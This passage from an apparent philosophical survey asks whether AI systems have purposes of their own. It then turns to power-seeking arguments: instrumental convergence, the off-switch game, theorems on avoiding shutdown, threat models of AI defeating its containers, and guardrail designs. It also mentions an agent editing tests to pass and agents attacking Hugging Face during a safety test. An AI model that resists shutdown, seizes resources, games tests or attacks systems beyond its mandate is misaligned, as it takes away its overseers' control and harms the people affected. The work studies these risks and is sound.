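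This idea offers an answer to Taylor's question of which of a torpedo's many results is its goal. A bacterium that swims towards sugar also burns fuel and slightly warms the water. But without sugar, the bacterium would eventually fall apart and stop swimming. That makes getting sugar different from the other results, and we can see this without consulting a designer.

The argument also helps distinguish a cell from a marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl. The marble can stay there forever without doing anything, but a cell in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes agents as systems in which goals replace equilibria.

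### Norms of the system's own

Autopoiesis alone does not explain why some conditions are worse than others for a cell that is still alive, since the cell either keeps producing itself or it doesn't. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on the theory of mind and life, argued in 2005 that an organism must also detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and do something about it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, included this in a definition of minimal agency with three conditions:

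1. The system is an individual. Its own activity separates it from its surroundings, so no observer has to decide where it ends.
2. The system is a source of activity. It changes how it interacts with its surroundings, and they do not simply push it around.
3. The system regulates this activity by norms of its own, so it can do well or badly by its own standard.

They add that an agent's activity helps sustain the agent. A candle flame partly fits this description, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but the flame does nothing different when the wax runs low.

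The gut bacterium *E. coli* fits much better. It swims in a straight line for a second or so, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. When the sugar concentration around it is rising, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the source. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that it also swims towards some sugars it cannot digest, much like the torpedoes that chased noisemakers instead of ships. But the torpedoes failed only by the navy's standard, whereas a bacterium that follows a useless sugar wastes energy it needs to stay alive, so its mistake doesn't depend on anyone else's standard.

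As Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, the definition does not require the agent to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even very simple proto-cells, chemical systems that maintain themselves but lack most of what a modern cell has, could be agents. Tomczyk uses the definition to argue that some groups, and some combinations of people and machines, could be autonomous agents.

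Today's AI systems do not clearly meet even the first condition. *The Resource Frame*, an essay on how AI differs from the products of evolution, explains that one AI "system" may combine dozens of models, each with its own speciality. Engineers can swap these models in and out, so they largely decide what belongs to the system.

### Rosen's closed loop

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen arrived at a similar view of the cell by asking what repairs it. Enzymes run a cell's metabolism, but they wear out, so something must replace them. Whatever replaces them also wears out and must itself be replaced, so the chain either goes on forever or loops back on itself.

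In Rosen's notation, a metabolism *f* turns food *A* into products *B*. A repair process *Φ* uses *B* to make fresh copies of *f*, and another process *β* makes fresh copies of *Φ*. Rosen showed that under certain mathematical conditions something in *B* can do *β*'s job, so the system doesn't need a fourth process to replace *β*. He called such a system "closed to efficient causation", meaning it contains whatever makes each of its working parts, although food and energy still come from outside.

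In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen claimed that no machine can be closed in this way. If we keep asking what makes each part of a machine, he argued, we eventually reach something outside it, such as an engineer. In an organism, each part's role depends on a whole that includes that part. Rosen thought that this kind of circularity could not be fully translated into step-by-step instructions, so no program could fully capture a closed system.

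If Rosen was right, no program could have an organism's organisation. But circularity alone is no problem for computers. A compiler turns code into a form that a machine can run, and programmers often write one in the language it compiles, then use it to compile itself. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's own loop in the lambda calculus, a notation that can express any computable procedure. Other critics have found fault with Rosen's proof, though his student A. H. Louie has defended it.

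Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, accepts that computer models can capture the loop, but is still convinced by Rosen's argument that a simulation must leave something out. Even if Rosen is right, his argument doesn't rule out programs being agents, because a program might be an agent without being a perfect model of a cell. Jaeger mostly relies on other arguments.

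### Jaeger's argument

Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher at the University of Vienna, says that nobody should call AI systems agents at all. His main argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent can set goals of its own and act on them.
2. Only a system that makes itself can do this. Because it has to keep making itself to exist, it has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay in existence.
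3. Programs do not make themselves. People supply their instructions, objectives and data, and the computers they run on.
4. So programs are not agents. When they seem to act, they do so on behalf of a person or organisation.

This gives Jaeger the reason Samuel lacked for treating a machine's aims differently from those a child gets from its parents. Jaeger can say that the child was already trying to stay alive before its parents taught it anything.

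Jaeger supports the argument with two other contrasts between organisms and programs. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs, but a cell has no such separation. Its genes specify the enzymes that read and copy the genes, and those enzymes work only after folding in conditions that the whole cell maintains. In Jaeger's view, a program in a robot still differs from an organism because people have to provide the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

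He concedes that programs could become agents if every physical process were a computation, since a program could then have whatever properties make a cell alive. But he thinks that treating every physical process as a computation confuses the process with our description of it. For example, we can calculate a planet's orbit without supposing that the planet is calculating anything.

Jaeger's remaining contrast is between "large" and "small" worlds, terms he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem has a definite starting point, a definite goal and a fixed set of possible steps, as in chess. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and the hard part is often working out what the problem is. Jaeger thinks programs never leave the small world that their code and data define. He argues that nothing is relevant to them because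 they have no life to lose.

Much of this resembles Dreyfus's argument about relevance, and recent AI raises similar problems for it. Jaeger listed intricate proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms beat people, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not count against him. But he also said that algorithms could not compete with people when problems are vague or need common sense. Language-model agents now often take on vague jobs, such as finding out why some customers' payments fail. In 2026, during a safety test at OpenAI, the company's agents carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jaeger could reply that everything the agents did came from patterns in their data, but being confined to a small world is not much of a limitation if that world can include most of what people have ever written.

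### Two kinds of complexity

Jaeger also argues that a program could not become an agent by passing some level of complexity. He says people who expect this are confusing two kinds of complexity.

A process is computationally complex if there is no shortcut to its result, as with the R pentomino in the Game of Life. Language models have an enormous amount of this complexity, which explains why they surprise people. Organisational complexity is about how a system's parts produce and limit one another, as the membrane and the metabolism do in a cell. Jaeger thinks agency depends on organisation and is "not a matter of size or scale". A model with ten times as many weights is no closer to agency in his view, because it is still a fixed procedure running on a computer that other people built.

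This is a good answer to anyone who thinks size alone could produce an agent. Whether it also rules out agency in programs organised differently depends on his second premise, that only a self-making system can have goals of its own.

That premise is open to doubt, because people have many goals that do nothing to keep them alive. Someone might spend an evening on a crossword, or give up a career to study medieval bells. Jaeger discusses a more extreme case, organisms that sacrifice themselves, and says that they mostly do it to benefit relatives. But solving a crossword helps nobody survive, and it is still the solver's own goal. A defender of the premise could say that such goals grow out of a life that depends on self-maintenance. That may be how they arose in people, but it doesn't show that they couldn't arise another way.

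### Simulated cells and built ones

Maturana, Varela and Uribe had already modelled a self-producing system on a computer in 1974. Their model is a grid with three kinds of particle. When two "substrate" particles are next to a "catalyst", they fuse into a "link". Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring, or membrane, around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and spare links cannot. Occasionally a link in the membrane decays and leaves a hole, and a spare link from inside drifts over and fills it.

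The model cell needed quite a lot of help from its programmers to maintain itself. When Varela and the engineer Barry McMullin rebuilt the model in 1997, they found it needed a rule that the original article had left out. The rule stopped spare links from joining one another beside the membrane, so that they stayed loose and available to repair it.

Jaeger accepts such models as imitations, but objects that the computer does not depend on the simulated membrane and that nothing physical falls apart if the simulated cell dies. Searle similarly said that a simulated fire burns nothing. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the model cell is alive, but it is less effective as an argument about AI agents in general. An agent that deletes a company's files has really deleted them, so if it lacks purposes of its own, the reason can't be that its actions are simulated.

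Engineers might also try to build a physical machine that maintains itself. Jaeger thinks this would require both a new kind of computer, in which software produces its own hardware, and materials more adaptable than any available now. If artificial general intelligence ever arrives, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory. This forecast about engineering is weaker than the claim that no artificial system could be an agent.

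It is also unclear how much of itself an agent would have to make. Humans cannot make nine of the amino acids that their proteins need, so they get them from food. Jaeger could reply that food is only raw material, and that an agent must make its own working parts. But a patient with a pacemaker relies on an essential working part that other people made, and still has purposes. If an agent can rely on some parts made by others, a robot that finds its own power and replaces most of its worn parts might at least be a borderline case.

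Jaeger adds that people can store a program, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works, while a cell must keep working to exist. But clinics have kept human embryos frozen for decades before a successful birth, so the ability to pause does not rule out purposes. The more important difference is that an active embryo builds and repairs itself, while a running program normally does not.

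### Oppression and programming

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) share Jaeger's opinion of current systems. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* defines basic agency as goal-directed action that responds to the environment. By this definition a bacterium has basic agency, and they do not think it requires consciousness. They deny that current AI has it, because designers fix a system's objectives in advance and the system cannot learn from what happens to it. But they allow that a future system might have basic agency without being conscious.

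Their point about learning fits a chatbot that answers each question separately, but it fits much less well for a language-model agent with a memory, which can change its plan after a failed test and apply the lesson the next day. So their case now depends mostly on where the objectives come from.

Formosa and colleagues also describe a more demanding kind of agency, which they call autonomous. A driverless car has more machine autonomy than a remote-controlled one, but an autonomous person can also reflect on their values and revise them. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and had their values forced on them. The comparison is a reasonable way to argue that AI lacks full autonomy, but it creates a problem for their claim about basic agency. People with imposed values are still agents, so the claim needs another explanation of why imposed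 objectives would prevent a program from being one.

### Imposed purposes without biology

In November 2026, *Mind & Language* published *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, 2026), which separates the argument about purposes from the argument about life. Shea argues that organisms and AI agents both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that only living things currently have purposes of their own, because those of AI agents come from outside. He does not think this difference exists because living things are made of cells. He thinks AI systems could develop purposes of their own, and he already sees "tiny hints" of this.

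Shea holds that purposes arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour, and that the two support each other. He gives a detailed version of such a theory, about the functions of behaviour, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Roughly, an outcome is a function of a system's behaviour if the system can reach it in a range of circumstances and the behaviour persists because of what that outcome did in the past. The outcome may have helped the individual survive, helped its ancestors reproduce, or been something the individual learned from.

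For example, a crow learns to break whelks by dropping them on rocks. It can do this in different winds and with whelks of different sizes. The crow keeps dropping whelks because this gets it food, and the food keeps it alive to drop more.

A language model's training also strengthens behaviour that led to good results. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, discusses the idea that histories of learning can give a system functions, as histories of natural selection do. So learning can't be the whole difference between crows and AI, and a better candidate is what the learning is for. The food a crow gets keeps it alive, but a high score in training does not sustain the model. *The Resource Frame* describes training as a search for parameters that do well on tasks people care about, in which a system's own persistence is not a target.

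If that is the difference, the conclusion would change for AI systems whose behaviour persisted because it kept them going, even if they had no cells. Suppose someone released a thousand AI agents that each had to earn enough money to pay for their own computing. Agents that ran out of money would shut down, and those with money to spare would make slightly altered copies of themselves. After many rounds, the remaining agents might bargain hard and save for bad months because these habits had kept agents like them running. People would have started the process but would no longer be choosing which habits survived.

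Whether to allow something like this is partly a human decision. Shea points out that people could instead develop AI systems as more and more powerful tools and leave organisms as the only source of purposes.

He also applies his verdict to AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not want. Suppose a company trains an agent to write code that passes tests, and the agent learns to edit the tests instead. Calling this goal "imposed" is odd, since nobody wanted the agent to have it. But it isn't the agent's own purpose in Shea's sense either, because the agent learned it by scoring well on somebody else's measure. This suggests that some goals are neither imposed nor the agent's own. It also means that disobedience is poor evidence that a machine has purposes of its own.

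### Goals and caring

Two weeks before Shea's announcement, the philosopher Tom Cochrane made a related argument in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). Cochrane thinks perceiving and thinking serve a goal, such as picking out some feature of the world, so a system with no goals of its own would have no mental states, conscious or unconscious. This conclusion is much broader than Shea's, which is about purposes.

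Cochrane accepts that AI agents form complicated sub-goals that nobody expected, but he says these are meaningless without the human goals they serve. He compares them to a footballer's attempt to run past a defender, which makes sense only if the player is trying to score, and scoring makes sense only if people are playing football.

The football example shows that sub-goals depend on larger goals, but not that the larger goal has to come from the player. A bored teenager whose father makes him play is still trying to get past the defender. Cochrane would probably reply that the teenager cares about something, perhaps avoiding an argument at home, and that an AI agent cares about nothing. He thinks AI is unlikely to care about anything independently, because in living things mental activity grows out of the processes that keep rebuilding the body. So his argument depends on the same link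 between purpose and self-maintenance as Jaeger's. Shea's position is easier to defend because he allows that purposes could have another source.

### Evolution as an outside source

Humans did not choose their basic goals. We get hungry and look after our children largely because ancestors who did so left more descendants. *Machine Intentions* describes sceptics who ask how an artefact, "no matter how complicated", could act of its own accord if its design fixes its purpose. Someone could ask the same about people, whose drives come from natural selection.

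Sceptics can answer that natural selection is not a person and has no purposes to impose. But this answer has a strange consequence if an engineer writes one program and a random process produces an identical one. The first program would have imposed purposes and the second would not, even though they work in exactly the same way. Jaeger can avoid this problem because neither program produces itself, so neither is an agent on his view. The objection from evolution therefore works against people who think that an outside origin disqualifies a goal, but not against people who think that an agent must maintain itself now.

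Soto gives another argument for the importance of history in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* Organisms come from a long line of ancestors that had to find food and avoid being eaten, and machines have no such past. She concludes that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they seem to have reflects the agency of the people who made them.

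Sheepdogs are a problem for the idea that a goal that serves others cannot be one's own. For generations, shepherds bred from the dogs that herded well, so the urge to herd exists because it was useful to humans. Yet a collie will try to round up children when nobody wants it to, and it would be strange to say that the urge is really the shepherds'. Unlike a program, though, a collie had ancestors that were alive and had purposes before anyone bred them for herding. Sheepdogs therefore show that selection for someone else's benefit can give an animal a new purpose of its own, but not that it can give a system its first purpose.

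Selection can also produce goals that differ from what it favours. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of hot meals. People want hot meals for their own sake, even if they never want children. Evolution could in principle have given people a single drive to have descendants, and they would then have wanted hot meals only as a means to that. Training might likewise leave an AI system with goals that differ from what its trainers were rewarding, although in Shea's terms this would not be enough to make those goals the system's own.

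A few biologists reject the claim that organisms have purposes. Svensson (2026) argued against both concepts in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology* and called agency redundant in a follow-up a week later. If organisms have no purposes, lacking them does not set AI apart. But natural selection can explain why hawks hunt without explaining what a particular hawk is doing when it dives. People who study the behaviour of individual animals might therefore need the concept of agency even if evolutionary biologists do not.

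### Whether the source matters

In March 1974, more than 28 years after the Second World War ended, the Japanese soldier Hiroo Onoda surrendered on the Philippine island of Lubang. He stopped fighting only when his former commander flew in to cancel his orders. Onoda's goal came from other people, and for nearly all of that time the army that gave it to him no longer existed. It was still his goal in the sense that he planned his days around it and killed people for it.

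Jaeger or Cochrane could say that Onoda had taken on the army's goal because of things he already cared about, such as honour, and that a program has no such concerns. This difference matters if agency requires caring. But the standard account of action doesn't require a system's desires to have any particular origin. A philosopher who accepts that account could agree with everything Jaeger says about cells and still think that some programs are agents, provided they have real beliefs and desires.

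The origin of a goal matters more when we ask whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself. A bacterium that runs out of sugar is worse off, but it is hard to say how a program is worse off when it fails at a task someone else gave it. Knowing the origin is less useful for predicting what the system will do. The islanders would have been in just as much danger from Onoda if his commander had told them exactly where the orders came from.

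## Why goal pursuit was thought dangerous without a mind, 2008 to 2026

In a March 2008 lecture in Memphis, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. He thought it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". If the robot is clever enough to work out that it can't win games while switched off, it has a reason to stop anyone unplugging it, no matter who gave it the goal of playing chess. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other people's computers and to steal whatever would help it play.

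These further aims are instrumental goals, worth having because they help achieve something else, so nobody would have to program them into the robot. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the lecture, Omohundro (2007) called them "drives" and argued that advanced AI systems would have them unless designers took care to prevent it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. His instrumental convergence thesis was that machines with very different final goals would still have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A machine that counts sand and one that calculates the digits of pi would each get further with more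 computers, and less far if someone switched it off early or changed its goal.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily make a system safe. Bostrom imagined a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might assign a 99% probability to having counted correctly, and counting again would raise that probability slightly. If no other action ranks higher under its goal, it will keep checking and keep acquiring resources to check with. A designer who anticipated this could prevent it by making the goal penalize the use of resources.

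Bostrom also put limits on the thesis. Seizing more resources may not be worth the effort for a system that has no easy way to gather them or that faces equally powerful rivals.

### What the argument requires

The argument applies only to a system with a goal that depends on later events, a model of the world that includes the system itself, and the ability to compare plans and carry out the best one. A modern chess program plans well enough to beat every human, but it doesn't resist when its user closes the window, because its model covers only the board. To resist being turned off, Omohundro's robot would need to model plugs and people as well as the chess game.

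The argument does not assume that the system is conscious, hates anyone or has an instinct for survival. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", and he accepted that a very intelligent system might have nothing much like human beliefs and desires. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people have a good instrumental reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

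The system also does not need a purpose of its own. Samuel had accepted that a machine could derive subsidiary intentions from its programmer's, and an intention to resist shutdown could be one of them. Wiener had warned about machines too fast for people to interrupt, and Omohundro added that a machine might have a reason to prevent people from interrupting it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that counts a clock as an agent, made the same point about consciousness in *Human Compatible* (2019): "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". Suppose an expert reads a program's code and predicts that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Russell thought that being told that the program will also be conscious should not change the expert's prediction.

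Russell thinks the danger comes from combining competence with the wrong objective. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), quotes an example in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the medical literature and thought of millions of compounds to test. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the quickest way to test them.

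Thorstad doubts that a system able to do this would misunderstand its instructions so badly. He put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. The model refused to infect anyone, explaining that the point of curing cancer was to save lives. Programmers once feared they would have to spell out what people mean by such a request. The reply is good evidence that language models grasp this meaning, but weaker evidence about what a system would do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, even though models of that kind can explain why hacking is wrong.

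Russell also thought that a machine could pursue goals without resisting shutdown if it was unsure what its goals should be. He and three colleagues showed this in 2016 with a small model called the off-switch game. In a version with invented numbers, a robot has a plan that its owner would value at +10 with 60% probability and at −20 with 40% probability.

- If the robot goes ahead at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
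- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits and leaves the owner free to switch it off, the owner will allow the plan only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone because it is uncertain what the plan is worth. If it were certain that the plan was worth +10, it would gain nothing by waiting, and waiting would lower its expected payoff if the owner sometimes pressed the switch by mistake. So Omohundro's conclusion holds most clearly for a system that treats its objective as certain.

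### A theorem about shutdown

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments without mathematics, and critics suspected them of projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modeled the world as a finite set of states with possible moves between them. A reward function assigns each state a number, a policy specifies which move to make in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They asked what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions.

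Suppose a robot will end up permanently in one of four states: shutdown, the kitchen, the garage or the garden. It can reach the last three only by staying on. Each state has a different reward, and the optimal policy leads to the state with the highest one. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, the optimal policy avoids shutdown for three quarters of reward functions. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, the figure would be 99%.

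Turner and colleagues proved a more general but less exact result. Of all the ways to rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown as favour shutdown. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, in which the game ends when a ghost catches the player. The "game over" screen is one state and a living player can reach thousands, so most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, make it optimal to stay alive.

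They also defined power as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Having more options helps an agent on average, even when its goal is unknown. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in a single state can expect 0.5, while one that can choose the best of two states can expect about 0.67, and the best of three, 0.75.

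The theorem relies on several assumptions that real systems do not meet:

- The policy is optimal. Training rarely finds the best possible policy for a complicated task.
- The world has a limited number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent is patient, and cares about its average reward over the long run. Suppose the robot has to pass through a corridor to reach the kitchen, the garage or the garden. A robot that cared only about its next reward would compare the corridor with shutdown, and the odds would be even.
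- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are much likelier than others.

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* relaxed the assumption of optimality. Their version covers many ways of making decisions, provided that changing the system's target can redirect it from one outcome to another. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about AI safety. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

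### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad mainly objects that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone swapped the values he gives to these two outcomes, he would rob her, and if the outcomes also included blackmail and murder, most rearrangements would favour a crime. This doesn't show that he is honest only by luck, because his upbringing did not choose his values by shuffling them, and training does not choose a machine's values that way either.

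He also shows how much the result depends on how states are counted. Suppose shutdown is replaced with "Dreamland", a network of harmless dream states that the robot can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has six states and the rest of the house still has three, the best of the nine is in Dreamland for two thirds of reward functions. By the same reasoning as before, most reward functions now send the robot there. Perhaps a sensible agent would regard all the dreams as much alike, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument that shutdown is unattractive relied on that number.

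This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. But it doesn't show that trained systems will accept shutdown, because training might discourage shutdown for reasons unrelated to counting. For example, if a company rewards an agent for finishing tasks, the agent gets less reward whenever a shutdown ends a run early.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from a gap in Bostrom's argument: power might be useful to a machine without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the delivery.

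Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. For any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, however the options are described. With more options, and with decisions that come one after another, Sia becomes biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires as they are, and choosing paths that offer more choices later. The last bias matches the robot example, where staying on kept three end states available.

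But a preference for more choices is different from a preference for survival. Suppose someone offers Sia up to five rounds of Russian roulette and lets it stop before any round. It has six plans: stop before the first, second, third, fourth or fifth round, or play all five. Five of the six plans begin with pulling the trigger. If Sia is equally likely to adopt each of the six, it will probably play, even though each round has a one-in-six chance of destroying it.

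Gallow also thinks that models like Turner's leave out too much of what an agent might care about. The robot's rewards depend only on which state it is in, but a real system that wanted to calculate pi might also prefer not to interrupt its calculations to get rid of humanity. Gallow concludes that the biases are real but only weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of Bostrom's thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He accepts that comparing how much power each option gives often doesn't help predict what an agent will choose. If one path leads to a choice between tea and coffee and another to a choice between juice and milk, neither gives more power in a way that every drinker would care about. But if a path leads to near-absolute power, an agent who takes it can then bring about almost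 any outcome, including nearly everything the other paths offer. Agents with almost any goal would therefore favour that path, as long as they don't mind how they reach the outcome. This makes the thesis most informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining that much power, and much less informative about more limited choices, such as a robot's choice between a kitchen and a garage.

Tarsney, like Gallow, assumes an agent that always maximises expected value. Neither shows that trained systems do this, so how a particular AI system will behave remains a question for experiments.

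### The conditions of Ngo and Carlsmith

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to define which systems the argument covers by three properties, without assuming perfect rationality. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is reasonably accurate about what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith put the chance that such systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 at about 5%, and raised this to more than 10% a year later.

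In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed that agency is a combination of six traits, each a matter of degree.

| Trait | What it involves | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Its model of the world includes itself | A weather model that leaves its own forecasts out of the picture |
| Planning | It considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A program that only ever breaks a question into smaller questions |
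| Consequentialism | It picks plans by their results | A program that follows fixed rules whatever happens |
| Scale | It cares about distant and long-term effects | A robot that cares about one room for the next hour |
| Coherence | Its parts work towards a single plan | A file manager that keeps deleting and remaking its backups |
| Flexibility | It changes its plan when circumstances change | A wasp that restarts the same routine each time someone disturbs it |

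Carlsmith's advanced capability condition concerns only performance, and an observer could also judge flexibility and scale largely from behaviour. The conditions about planning and awareness are more demanding, because they require the system to represent the world and itself, and to use these representations to choose what to do. Ngo took a realist position by rejecting Dennett's intentional stance for this purpose. He argued that an observer needs to know roughly what goals a system has before using the stance, and nobody knows that about a new kind of neural network.

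A system that met all nine conditions would come close to being an agent on the standard account, because states that work much like beliefs and desires would cause its behaviour. It still would not need to be conscious, keep itself alive, or care about anything. Ngo wrote of an agent's own goals, but he meant the goals a system works towards, which could still come from training, as opposed to the ones its designers selected it to serve. Jaeger could agree that a program met all the conditions and still deny that it was an agent, but the program would be no less dangerous.

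Inner representations matter here only because of what they enable a system to do. A version of Block's lookup table that listed every move in a successful takeover would do as much damage as a system that planned the takeover itself. Nobody can build such a table, so planning is the most likely way for a program to become this dangerous in situations its makers never considered.

Carlsmith also explained how harm from a goal-pursuing system would differ from an ordinary accident. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can be terrible, but the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to defeat the people cleaning it up. A capable system with a bad objective might try to defeat the people containing it, planning around each new safeguard. This is the best reason to think that agency, at least in the sense of goal-directed planning, makes automated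 systems more dangerous.

### Intelligence without agents

If the danger comes from planning towards goals in the outside world, engineers might avoid it by building intelligent systems that do not plan in that way. Ngo thought this was possible in principle. The human visual system does very sophisticated processing without having goals, and he expected that agency would not appear in AI unless training favoured it.

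In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people could have superhuman AI abilities in the form of many separate services, each with a limited task, time and resources. He thought it was wrong to picture advanced AI as one mind with one set of goals. An excellent translation service would require broad knowledge of the world but no goal beyond translating the next document. For a bridge design, one service could propose several plans, others could look for faults, and engineers could choose. A collection of such services could even develop new AI.

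Limits on time and resources answer Bostrom's argument, because a system whose task ends in ten minutes gains little by protecting its existence next year. The weak point is how the services connect. If one service makes plans, another carries them out and a third reports the results, the whole could meet Ngo's conditions even though no single part does. Drexler accepted that people could build agents out of services, but argued that they did not have to do so to get the benefits.

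Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop it. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. If the evidence left a 70% chance that a drug was safe and a 30% chance that it was poisonous, the system should report both numbers, whereas an overconfident system would call the drug safe.

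Ordinary language models are trained to imitate people and then to please them. Bengio and colleagues worried that systems could pick up human goals, including self-preservation, from both kinds of training. Their proposed Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as something a person wrote, perhaps falsely or for a reason, and try to explain why they wrote it. For example, it would treat an advertisement that calls cigarettes healthy as evidence about advertisers rather than about the effects of smoking.

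A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded in training for forecasts that came true might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. One precaution is to train it only on questions about past events, since no answer can change those. People could also turn the system into part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action would earn the most money and having another program carry out the answer. Scientist AI therefore needs restrictions on how people use it as well as the right training.

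### Economic pressure

The usual reply to both proposals is that people will build agents anyway because agents are more useful. One premise of Carlsmith's argument is that there will be strong incentives to build planning systems, and Ngo expected economic pressure to favour whichever training methods produced the most agentic AI. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would also learn better, since they can choose which experiments to run and which data to look at.

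Requiring a person to approve every step creates a commercial problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a task takes 2,000 steps and each approval takes 30 seconds. The approvals alone would take almost 17 hours. A competitor whose system works without them could finish the same task overnight.

By the end of 2026 this reply looks largely correct. Leading companies train and sell their models as agents, and customers use them, alone or in teams, for long tasks that nobody supervises step by step. Tarsney pointed out in 2025 that a language model is not much of an agent by itself but can be part of a larger system that is, so the same model can answer questions in one program and do the planning for an agent in another. Drexler's picture of many specialised services has also fared poorly, since a few general models now do much of the work he expected separate systems to do.

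One part of his proposal has done better. Most commercial agents work on a task someone gives them and stop when it is finished, so their goals are narrower than those of Omohundro's chess robot. How much safety this provides depends on how long the tasks become, because shutdown would leave more work undone for an agent with a month left on its task than for one with ten minutes left.

Bengio and colleagues had expected companies to keep building agents, so they also proposed using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent took an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if the probability was too high. The guardrail would have to be fast, and at least as good as the agent at foreseeing consequences. Its threshold would also have to be very low. If the guardrail allowed every action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance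 of serious harm, an agent that took 10,000 independent actions just below that limit would have about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once.

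## Harm from automated control without an agent, 2010 to 2026

Programs that plan nothing have also done serious damage. In May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, partly because of automated trading. That November the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their trading systems. It first used the rule to punish Knight Capital, for a trading-system failure on 1 August 2012 that cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

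### Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. Its order-routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to different exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, an old function of this program.

Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once the small orders added up to the amount the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

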